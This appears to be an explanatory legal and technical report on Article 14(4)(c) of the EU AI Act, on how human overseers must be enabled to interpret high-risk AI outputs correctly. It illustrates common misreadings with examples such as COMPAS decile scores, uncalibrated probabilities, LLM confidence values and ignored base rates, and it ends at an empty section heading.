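# How human overseers misread AI outputs, and what Article 14(4)(c) of the EU AI Act requires

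## What does Article 14(4)(c) require, and of whom?

Under Article 14(4)(c) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, certain AI systems must reach the organisations that use them in a form that lets the people supervising them interpret their output correctly. "Output" covers whatever the system gives these people, such as a prediction, score, label, ranking or recommendation, and they can misread any of these. For example, a number from 1 to 10 that ranks a loan applicant against earlier borrowers looks much like a probability. A bank employee who reads it as one will misjudge the applicant, whether or not she follows the system's advice.

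The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from practices that the EU bans, such as social scoring, down to uses with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems come directly below the bans and must meet the Act's strictest product requirements. A system can be high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating loan applicants. Annex I lists older EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the laws require an outside body to assess the product.

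The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. Both definitions are in Article 3, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act refers to the people who supervise the system only as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned"; this report calls them "overseers". When a hospital licenses triage software, the vendor is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the nurse who checks the software's ranking of patients is the overseer.

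One organisation can hold more than one role. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. On the wording of Article 25(1)(c), an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have the same duties to its own recruiters as a vendor would have had.

### The wording

Paragraph 4 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the system to be "provided to the deployer in such a way" that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. Point (c) is "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output, taking into account, for example ...". The other four are understanding the system's capacities and limits (a), staying aware of automation bias (b), disregarding or overriding an output (d), and stopping the system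 (e).

Article 14(4)(c) is worded as a requirement on the system, but the duty falls on the provider. Article 16(a) requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which includes Article 14, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a reprint of the official text, confirms. The words "provided to the deployer" also refer to the hand-over, so an authority checking compliance would look at what the provider delivered: the screens, the labels, the manual and any training that the manual prescribes. The provider remains responsible after the hand-over. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply to correct it, so steady reports that users mistake a rank for a probability could oblige the provider to change the display.

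The key word in paragraph 4 is "enabled". The provider must make it possible for overseers to interpret the system's output correctly, but nothing in the paragraph guarantees that each of them will. Article 14(5) is stricter. It forbids a deployer to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it (with an exception for some police, migration and border uses). Point (c) contains no such prohibition. An overseer who had a clear screen, a clear manual and proper training but still misread a score has not broken Article 14.

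Even so, if competent overseers keep misreading the same score in the same way, the provider will struggle to maintain that it enabled them to read it. Article 9(5), on risk management, requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will use the system. Oversight under Article 14 must also address "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines by reference to foreseeable human behaviour. If a vendor knows that customers treat its ranking tool's ranks as probabilities, an explanation of the difference on page 60 of the manual would therefore be a weak defence. This is an inference from the text, which no authority has yet applied.

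The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the effort required vary with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, the factors listed in Article 14(3). The qualifier may also let a provider do less on some of the five points. For example, a physical stop button makes little sense for software that only prints a credit score. Point (c) is harder to relax, because a system that informs a human decision is of no use to someone who cannot tell what its output means. Proportionality therefore probably affects how much help the provider must supply, but seldom removes the duty altogether.

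The Act does not define "correctly interpret". Article 13, on transparency, uses "interpret" without the adverb, so point (c) at least implies that an interpretation can be wrong and that the provider must take this into account. Point (c) introduces interpretation tools with "for example", so they illustrate what counts and no particular tool is compulsory, but lawyers disagree about whether the provision still requires explanations of individual outputs. The word "available" probably also ties the duty to technical progress. Under Article 8(1), providers must meet the requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a display that was adequate in one year may look inadequate a few years later.

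### Misinterpretation and automation bias

Point (b) deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This is easy to confuse with point (c), but the difference is important.

Suppose a bank's credit tool gives each applicant a decile score, which is a rank from 1 to 10 relative to a reference group, not a probability. One applicant gets an 8. Of every 100 past borrowers with that score, 6 failed to repay, and the tool recommends approving the loan. The loan officer takes the 8 to mean an 80% chance of default, concludes that the recommendation must be a mistake, overrides it and refuses the loan. Point (d) secures her freedom to override the tool, but she used that freedom wrongly because she did not know what the score meant, not because she relied on the tool too much.

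A radiologist might have the opposite problem, interpreting the tool's output correctly but relying on it too much. He knows exactly what "no finding" means on the screen, including the share of tumours that the tool misses, but he still signs off the fortieth scan of the afternoon without looking at it.

The two errors need different remedies. A warning not to trust the machine too readily is aimed at the radiologist's problem. The same warning would make the loan officer more willing to override the system, but she would still misread its output. The errors can also occur together, as when an officer reads an 8 as 80% and then defers to a recommendation to refuse. The wording of (c) is stronger than that of (b). Under (b), overseers need only be able to "remain aware" of a tendency, while (c) concerns their ability to interpret the output correctly.

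Point (a), on capacities and limitations, is closer to (c), but it concerns the system as a whole. It covers knowing that the credit tool performs worse for applicants under 25, while (c) covers knowing that this applicant's 8 is a rank.

### How the duties divide

Article 13 governs what the provider must tell the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 13* page, and it must come with instructions that are clear and comprehensible to them. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures, including the technical ones that help with interpretation. "Where applicable", they must contain information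 that enables deployers to interpret the output, a requirement that bears directly on point (c).

Moreira, Freitas and Novais, in *Towards transparent AI*, complain that "where applicable" is unclear. It could mean "where technically possible", or "where the field of use or some other law requires it". The complaint is fair, but the ambiguity matters less than it might seem. Neither the general transparency duty in Article 13(1) nor Article 14(4)(c) has this qualifier, so a provider that read the phrase narrowly would still have to make the output interpretable. Moreira and colleagues also observe that instructions exist before anyone uses the system, and so need not explain any single case. This matters more in practice, because the loan officer can learn from a manual that 8 is a rank, but not why this applicant received it.

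Article 14(3) gives the provider two ways to secure oversight, which it may combine. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, for instance by printing "riskier than 70% of past borrowers; 6 in 100 at this level did not repay" next to the 8. Or it can identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a short course for loan officers. The provider must identify the measures in both cases. Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design first, as far as technically feasible, and ranks information and training lower. A provider that left a confusing screen as it is and prescribed a course would therefore find that choice difficult to defend, even though Article 14(3) alone would permit it.

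Under Article 26, deployers must take measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions, and they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They remain free to organise their own staff and resources. Article 26(2) does not mention interpretation or expressly require deployers to test whether overseers can read the output. But a deployer could hardly call an overseer competent if that person did not know what the main number on the screen stands for.

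In the bank example, if the vendor's screen showed only "8/10" and the manual never defined it, the vendor has a compliance problem under Articles 13 and 14. If the manual required a training course and the bank skipped it, the bank has a compliance problem under Article 26. If the display was clear and the bank trained its staff properly, the Act probably makes neither company answerable for wrongly refusing the applicant.

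Article 4 sets a looser duty concerning the AI literacy of staff generally. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) kept its stricter wording, so overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence and training.

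### Who can be fined

Article 99, which sets the penalties, does not list Article 14 among the provisions whose breach can be fined. However, a provider whose system fails point (c), or whose instructions fail Article 13, can be fined for breaching its obligations under Article 16. The text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. For small and medium-sized firms, and since the Omnibus for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower of the two figures applies. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum fine of €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €10 million faces a maximum of €300,000. Authorities must weigh the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected and whether the operator was negligent. Each member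 state decides whether and how far its own public bodies, such as welfare offices, police forces and public hospitals, can be fined.

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises many systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, it can use the new Article 75c to fine a breach of any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99, so the fine does not have to rely on Article 16.

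That list does not include overseers. Article 99(1) provides for penalties against "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. An employee who misreads a score is none of these. A self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system is both deployer and overseer, and could be fined for neglecting a deployer's duties under Article 26, but not for the misreading itself. In either case, the individual may face consequences under employment law or professional liability rules.

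### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply to anyone. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

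The postponement did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 26. The Omnibus's list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. The European Commission flags amended passages in its consolidated text, and flags none in Articles 13 and 14.

A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the new rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the first unit of a given type and model was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A bank could therefore keep using a confusing scoring tool from 2026 indefinitely, provided that the vendor does not significantly change its design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Under the Omnibus, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission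 must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people equally well, and in those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14.

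## What counts as a correct interpretation, and how could it be checked?

The Act does not define "correctly interpret", so authorities and courts will have to decide how much an overseer must know about an output. Recruitment software shows how far the possible answers differ. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the system extracts text from CVs and job descriptions, converts each into a list of numbers, measures how similar the lists are and ranks the applicants by the result. A recruiter using such a system might see, for example, that an applicant scored 0.82 and came fourth.

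On the narrowest reading, the recruiter interprets 0.82 correctly if she knows that it measures the similarity between a CV and a job description, not an 82% chance that the applicant would do the job well. On a more demanding reading, she would also need to know how often the system gives high scores to unsuitable people, and whether 0.82 differs meaningfully from the 0.80 of the applicant in fifth place. On the most demanding reading, she would also need to know why this applicant got 0.82, for instance whether the score came from the applicant's work experience or from the layout of the CV.

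Correct interpretation requires at least knowing what quantity the output represents, since anyone who mistakes a similarity for a probability has misinterpreted it by any standard. The Act's text also gives good support for requiring overseers to know how reliable the output is. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, and Recital 74, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, urges providers to communicate performance figures in a way that avoids misunderstandings. The system's overall accuracy arguably belongs under point (a), on capacities and limitations, but the margin of error around one applicant's score concerns the output itself. The main dispute is over whether overseers must also understand the reasons for an output.

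A smaller difficulty is that the Act does not define "output". *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) pointed out that the proposed Act gave only examples, such as predictions and decisions, and the final Act does the same. Computer scientists distinguish internal outputs, such as the weight a model gives to each factor, from external ones, such as the final label. In recruitment, the similarity score is an intermediate result and the ranking is the final one, but a recruiter who sees both can misread either. It is therefore safer for a provider to treat everything on the overseer's screen as output.

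### How the wording changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal already required that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account in particular the characteristics of the system" and the interpretation tools and methods available. The final text drops the characteristics of the system and replaces "in particular" with "for example".

In *Explainability in AI Policies*, a survey of policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) saw the change as a retreat. They were assessing the November 2022 version from the Council, which represents the member states. In their view, it turned the use of interpretation methods from a requirement into a possibility, and the Council's amendments as a whole moved the Act away from explanations for users and towards traceability and oversight.

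They are right that the tools became optional, but the change was smaller than this suggests. The proposal referred only to "available" tools and did not expressly oblige a provider to create any. Both versions include the duty to make correct interpretation possible. The Act also still addresses the system's characteristics, since point (a) covers its capacities and limitations.

Point (a) also changed. The proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which Gyevnar and colleagues thought surely impossible for a black-box model, one whose inner workings people cannot follow. The final text requires overseers only to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) similarly read points (a) and (c) of a nearly final version as requiring an understanding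 of the system's limitations, though not necessarily of all its details.

### Does point (c) require explanations?

Some explanation tools use feature attribution, which lists the factors that counted most, such as the low income that weighed against Mr Smith's loan application. Others give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, Mr Smith would have received the loan if his income had been €10,000 higher. Both are "local" explanations because they concern one output, whereas a "global" explanation describes how the system works as a whole.

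Gyevnar and colleagues made the most direct textual argument that point (c) calls for local explanations. They read "interpretation tools and methods" as the Act's term for explainable AI, the research field that develops such tools, and concluded that the proposal seemed to require explanations after the system gives its output.

An argument from purpose is more persuasive. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) linked point (c) to point (d): interpreting the output should enable overseers to decide whether to override it. A loan officer may know that an 8 is a rank and that 6 in 100 borrowers at that level failed to repay. If she does not know which facts produced the 8, she may find it hard to tell whether this applicant is an exception. But she can sometimes see that the system is wrong without knowing what produced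 the 8, for example when the file contains a new employment contract that the system never received.

Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas took a middle position in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). They found that the proposal did not specifically require explanations of individual outputs, known as local explanations, because its transparency rules concerned global explanations. But they also considered local explanations essential for effective human oversight. If that is true, the general duty in Article 14(1) to make effective oversight possible would indirectly require local explanations. In their view, whether an output needs one depends on the time available to the user, the user's expertise and what is at stake, and they wanted the Commission to issue guidelines on this.

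In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti and colleagues (2023) argued that the proposed AI Act pursued its aims through transparency, including documentation, and human oversight. They argued that it neither required explainable AI nor banned black-box systems, and noted that explanation techniques still had technical limitations.

The final wording supports the reading of Panigutti and colleagues, because "for example" makes interpretation tools optional. Gyevnar and colleagues may still be right about what "interpretation tools" mainly refers to, although the phrase could also cover a plain legend beside a score. The argument from purpose still applies, but it is weaker because point (c) applies "as appropriate and proportionate". If overseers cannot recognise a system's errors without seeing reasons for its outputs, and a sound method of supplying those reasons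 exists, a provider that left it out would have trouble showing that it had enabled correct interpretation. For a simpler system, a clear label and an error rate may be enough.

Article 86, which was not in the 2021 proposal, gives people affected by certain decisions a right to obtain from the deployer an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. One can argue that point (c) does not require an explanation, because legislators wrote an explicit duty to explain where they wanted one. One can also argue that a bank can hardly explain a refusal to the applicant if its own loan officer does not know what drove the score. This second argument gives banks a practical reason to demand explanation tools from vendors, but it does not change what Article 14 requires.

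### The problem of ambiguous explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) raises an objection that does not depend on the wording. It examines methods that explain a black-box model's decision after the fact. Such a model may use dozens or hundreds of facts about each person, and no general method can summarise everything it does, so these methods describe its behaviour only for a single case. Different methods, or different settings of one method, can give different accounts of the same decision, and the party providing the explanation can pick the one that suits it without anyone noticing. An outside examiner can at best check whether an account is consistent with the decision.

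The objection concerns "adversarial" situations, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has little incentive to help the applicant contest the refusal. Bordt and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful when the parties cooperate, as when a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it.

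Point (c) concerns explanations that a provider gives to an overseer, which looks more like the cooperative case. A vendor normally wants loan officers to use its tool well, but it also wants to sell the tool, and explanations that make every score look sensible help it sell. Bordt and colleagues treat a system's developer and user as a single party because their interests usually align. An explanation may therefore satisfy both the vendor and the bank and still mislead the loan officer about why the applicant got an 8.

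This is a problem for the reading that overseers must know the reasons for an output. If several conflicting accounts of a score are equally defensible, it is unclear what it would mean to understand its reasons correctly. Models simple enough for people to follow avoid the problem, but the Act does not require providers to use them.

Overseers also need to interpret explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues argued that regulators should assess an explanation tool together with the system it explains. If so, the explanation is part of the output, and the overseer must be able to interpret it correctly too. They added that a wrong explanation is arguably more damaging than none.

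*Assessing XAI Methods against AI Act Requirements* (2026) distinguishes between algorithms that extract information from a model and methods that present it to users. It covers only the algorithms, on the ground that legal requirements typically concern content and a reasonable level of clarity. That scope may suit Article 13's list of what the instructions must contain, but it suits point (c) less well, because an overseer can misread accurate information if the screen presents it badly.

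### Comprehension is only one part of oversight

An overseer who interprets an output correctly may still be unable to act on it. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, groups the Act's requirements for effective oversight under three headings: the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her chapter on Article 14, which appeared in a legal commentary in May 2026. Point (c) falls under comprehension. A civil servant who understands a fraud score, but has two minutes per file and no power to depart from the score, meets the comprehension requirement but not the other two.

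Fink also warns that officials may be formally accountable for decisions they lack the understanding or time to influence. In her view, people are not good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but they can give those affected a hearing. This suggests that, however point (c) is read, knowing what a score means helps an official hear an applicant's objection and see where it bears on the score, but does not enable her to verify the score.

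A provider could nearly satisfy the wording of point (b) by warning overseers about automation bias, and an overseer could sincerely agree with the warning while still approving every recommendation. Workload, targets and the order of information on the screen also affect how much people rely on a system, and the provider controls only some of these. Enforcement would also be difficult. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, see no clear standard yet for deciding when overseers recognise their own bias.

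### Checklists and experiments

For most Annex III systems, including tools for recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance before the system goes on the market. The method therefore matters a great deal. Langer and colleagues describe two methods at opposite extremes.

One approach is a checklist, which an auditor might use to confirm that overseers have received adequate training or that a stop button exists. This is inexpensive, but the auditor learns only that the training took place. Langer and colleagues add that no checklist could be complete, since one can always add items about the overseers' skills, working hours and so on.

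The other extreme is an experiment in which real overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly. A provider could also compare several displays or kinds of explanation. Such experiments provide evidence about what people actually do, but they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from a hospital may not hold in a bank. It is also unclear how often to repeat them when the software or the staff change. Small firms would find these demands especially hard to meet. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

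They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are not clear enough. That trigger seems wrong for point (c). A provider can satisfy every checklist item on manuals and training, and this clear result would not trigger an experiment, even if most overseers still mistake a rank for a probability.

Point (c) is also easier to test than some of the requirements that worry Langer and colleagues. They stress, for example, that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so testers have no agreed right answer. But there are often right answers to questions about what an output means and how reliable it is. In a few minutes, a vendor could show loan officers a sample screen and ask what the 8 stands for, how many of 100 past borrowers with an 8 failed to repay, and whether a 7 would have meant a noticeably different risk. The test would still need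 a pass mark, which the Act does not supply. If 24 of 30 trained officers answered correctly, lawyers could argue either way about whether the vendor had "enabled" the other six. Questions about why the system gave a particular applicant an 8 would be much harder to mark, because of the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe.

The test has to measure an officer's interpretation separately from her decision. If researchers record only that she wrongly approved a loan, they cannot tell whether she misread the score or understood it and trusted it too much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a search for signs of trouble, which succeeds only if the relevant information is available to overseers, they notice it and they interpret it correctly. An error rate that appears nowhere on the screen is a failure of availability. If it appears in small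 grey type, the officer may not notice it. If it is prominent, she may see it but mistake it for the share of applicants the bank refuses.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template in which organisations record who oversees a system, which signals they receive and how they interpret them. The team tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Filling in the template can expose a badly designed process before anyone runs an experiment. But the completed template shows how overseers are supposed to interpret signals, so a provider would still have to find out whether they do.

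The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues shows what a detailed checklist looks like in practice. Researchers in Pisa developed it with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo for recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, on technical documentation, into 94 requirements and 488 questions. Four of the questions concern point (c). They ask:

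- which information and interpretability tools the provider supplies;
- how overseers learn to interpret outputs and explanations;
- whether a third party's general-purpose model generates the explanations and, if so, how the provider deals with their possible unreliability;
- which other explanation methods the provider could adopt.

A provider could answer all four questions without finding out whether a recruiter understands a score. The questions also focus heavily on explanations, and the toolkit's worked example says that recruiters should understand why a candidate received a certain score. The text of point (c) does not require this, and it may be hard to achieve in the toolkit's own scenario, where the recruitment vendor uses a closed model. The model's developer must give the vendor only fairly general documentation, and keeps the fuller technical file for the AI Office and national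 authorities. The vendor remains responsible for compliance even if it cannot see how the model arrived at 0.82.

The toolkit's most useful questions for point (c) appear under Article 13. One is how the provider verifies that deployers interpret the output correctly, for instance through surveys after deployment, and how it corrects the design if they do not. Another is whether the provider tests different amounts of information on users or simulates misuse. A third is how recruiters learn that two candidates' scores are too close to tell apart statistically. A provider can answer these questions properly only by collecting evidence from users, which brings the checklist close to an experiment.

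That evidence has to be about understanding. Maxwell and Dumas list users' satisfaction, trust and understanding among the things researchers measure when evaluating explanations, but a recruiter may be satisfied with an explanation she has misunderstood. Scores for the quality of an explanation cannot replace evidence of understanding either. Sovrano and colleagues distinguish the explainability of information from its truth, since a high-quality explanation can still be wrong.

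### Standards and guidance

European technical standards could eventually settle some of these questions. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers may use another method, but they then have to show that their system complies.

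The standards bodies originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, but have since split the work. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, still lists the old combined scope for prEN 18229-1. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from May 2026, Part 1 covers only logging. Transparency is now covered by prEN 18229-2, according to the project entry in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

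Human oversight is now covered by prEN 18229-3, a draft standard that the German standards institute (DIN) published on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft contains requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and DIN describes it as not specific to any sector. Such a general standard could require providers to test comprehension, but it is unlikely to specify how many loan officers must understand a decile score. As a draft, prEN 18229-3 gives providers no presumption of conformity.

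Gyevnar and colleagues doubted that standards bodies were well placed to do this work, because they thought industry influence would lead these bodies to favour transparency that helps companies demonstrate compliance over transparency that helps users. For point (c), the main question is whether the final standard requires evidence from overseers or only documents from providers.

The European Commission has also promised guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, which is where an explanation of "correctly interpret" would belong. It announced them in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), which cover only whether a system is high-risk. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

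## How do people misread scores, probabilities and confidence values?

A useful comprehension test for overseers would target mistakes that are easy to make when reading outputs. An overseer may mistake one kind of number for another, such as a rank for a probability, or recognise a probability but misjudge what it means for the case in front of her. Much of the evidence comes from the United States or from laboratory tasks, outside the Act's scope. Some of it shows only that an output is easy to misread, not that people do so.

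### A rank read as a probability

COMPAS, a tool from the US company Northpointe, gives offenders decile scores for their risk of reoffending. Krafft (2017) explains the scores in a German master's thesis, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation*. Northpointe used a questionnaire to calculate raw scores for a norm group of 7,381 people in jail, in prison or on probation, then sorted the group by raw score and divided it into ten equal parts. A new defendant's decile score is the number of the part that their raw score falls into. An 8 means that the defendant scored higher than about 70% of the norm group.

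Krafft compared the scores with whether people later reoffended, using records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica published. Northpointe describes deciles 8 to 10 as high risk relative to the norm group. On the general scale, 57.82% of people in those deciles reoffended within two years, compared with 36.2% of everyone in the data. On the scale for violent offences, the figures were 17.76% and 8.7%.

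A judge who took an 8 on the violence scale to mean 80% would therefore overestimate the risk more than fourfold. She also could not use one conversion for both scales, because the same deciles corresponded to about 18% on the violence scale and 58% on the other. The exact percentages are uncertain because it is unclear from the records how the sheriff's office defined reoffending, or whether everyone was free for the full two years.

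The way a score is displayed may lead people to mistake a rank for a probability. Northpointe's *Sample Risk Assessment COMPAS Results*, a 2006 form, places decile scores under the headings "Low", "Medium" and "High". For needs such as substance abuse, the headings are "Unlikely", "Probable" and "Highly Probable", although the number below them is a rank.

Critics say that even the Supreme Court of Wisconsin misread COMPAS, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The defendant had received high scores on all three risk scales and objected to the trial court's use of them in sentencing. The justices ruled against him, finding that other, independent factors supported the trial court's decision and that the scores had not determined it (opinion text on FindLaw).

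In *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms*, Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp (2020) repeat legal scholar Leah Wisser's criticism that the court treated COMPAS as a measure of individual risk, although its designers built it to compare offenders with similar characteristics. In their hypothetical example, a man with violent convictions and a woman with no record could both score 4 if the tool ranked them against different groups, even though she is far less likely to reoffend. Costa and colleagues also cite a concurring justice who called the court's "lack of understanding" of COMPAS a significant problem.

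The criticism probably goes too far. CaseBriefsCo's case summary, *State v. Loomis*, states that COMPAS compares an offender with a similar group and does not predict his specific likelihood of reoffending. It adds that the report prepared for sentencing explained how to use the scores and warned against misusing them. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the justices cautioned that future uses could violate due process if judges did not fully understand the tool's limits. The case is good evidence that judges found the tool hard to understand, but not that any of them read an 8 as 80%.

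According to Costa and colleagues, Wisser also found that Northpointe removed the section on understanding the score from its guide for practitioners between 2012 and 2017. The Act does not govern Wisconsin's courts, but a provider in the EU that removed such a section would have trouble defending its instructions under Article 13.

### A raw score read as a calibrated probability

Many models produce a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but is only a score, like the similarity of 0.82 in the recruitment example. Others do estimate a probability, but badly. A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the cases to which it gives 80%, about 80% turn out positive. In symbols, P(positive | stated probability = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p* that the tool gives. These invented figures compare a calibrated tool with an uncalibrated one:

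| Probability on screen | Positives per 100 cases, calibrated tool | Positives per 100 cases, uncalibrated tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 |
| 80% | 80 | 45 |

In both tools, a higher number means a higher risk, so a provider that tested only the ranking could miss the difference. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) warn of this in *Forks Over Knives*, their review of criminal justice tools. Developers often report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A tool can have a high AUC even if its scores are far from the true probabilities.

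An overseer cannot discover the problem from a single case either, because a default by a borrower with a stated 80% risk is consistent with both tools. Someone has to compare many predictions with many outcomes and tell her the result. Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. A tool that gave every defendant in the Broward data a 36% risk of reoffending would be calibrated for that group but would not help a judge tell one defendant from another.

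Language models can give a confidence value on request, but it may be unrelated to their accuracy. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, tested three models on 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. The researchers asked each model whether each image showed a fracture and how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images but classified only 54.6% of the children correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

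GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", so a doctor who saw "no fracture, confidence 10" could not tell whether the model was very unsure of its answer or had put the chance of a fracture at 10%. For all three models, the confidence values were no better than chance at separating fractures from healthy wrists. By contrast, the probabilities from a smaller network the team had trained on wrist X-rays broadly matched the observed fracture rates.

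The study tested older, general-purpose models that their makers have since replaced, so its figures do not describe current models. It shows that a precise-looking confidence value can carry almost no information. It does not show how many doctors would believe such a value, because the team did not test doctors.

### The base rate ignored

Suppose a screening tool has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of every 100 people who are ill, and a specificity of 91%, so it clears 91 of every 100 who are healthy. A doctor who sees a flag may mistake the sensitivity for the chance that the patient is ill, and conclude that this chance is 90%. The chance that a flagged patient is ill is called the positive predictive value, and it also depends on how common the illness is.

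If the tool screens 10,000 people and 1% are ill, there are 100 ill people, of whom it flags 90. It also flags 9% of the 9,900 healthy people, which makes 891 false alarms. Only 90 of the 981 flagged people are ill, or about 9%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The same tool gives very different results among 10,000 people with other base rates:

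| Share of people who are ill | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 891 | 9% |
| 10% | 900 | 810 | 53% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 450 | 91% |

A predictive value from a study can therefore mislead a hospital with different patients. The specially trained network in the wrist study had a positive predictive value of 87.6% in a sample where half the children had fractures. If one child in ten had a fracture, the value would fall to about 44% with the same sensitivity and specificity. Haupt and colleagues warn against applying their predictive values to ordinary clinical practice.

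*Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a breast screening tool that scores mammograms from 0 to 1. Among mammograms that score 0.2 or above, 98% are false alarms, and among those that score below 0.2, 0.24% turn out to be cancer. Cancer is therefore about eight times more likely at a score of 0.2 or above (2% compared with 0.24%), but it is still unlikely. A radiologist needs both facts to interpret the score correctly.

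Base rates also explain why COMPAS could rank people moderately well and still be wrong about most of those it ranked most likely to commit violence. Its violence scale had an AUC of 0.68 in the Florida data. Krafft took the 1,085 people with the highest raw scores, the same number as had reoffended violently, and found that only 220 of them, about 20%, had done so. Krafft mainly argues that the positive predictive value is closer to a judge's decision than AUC, which Northpointe advertised. A judge who took 0.68 to mean that 68% of high scorers would commit violence would overestimate the rate more than threefold.

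These calculations show how large the error can be, but they don't measure how often overseers make it. If a provider's instructions gave only sensitivity and specificity, a doctor would still need the local base rate and the formula above to work out what a flag meant.

### A label that hides a range

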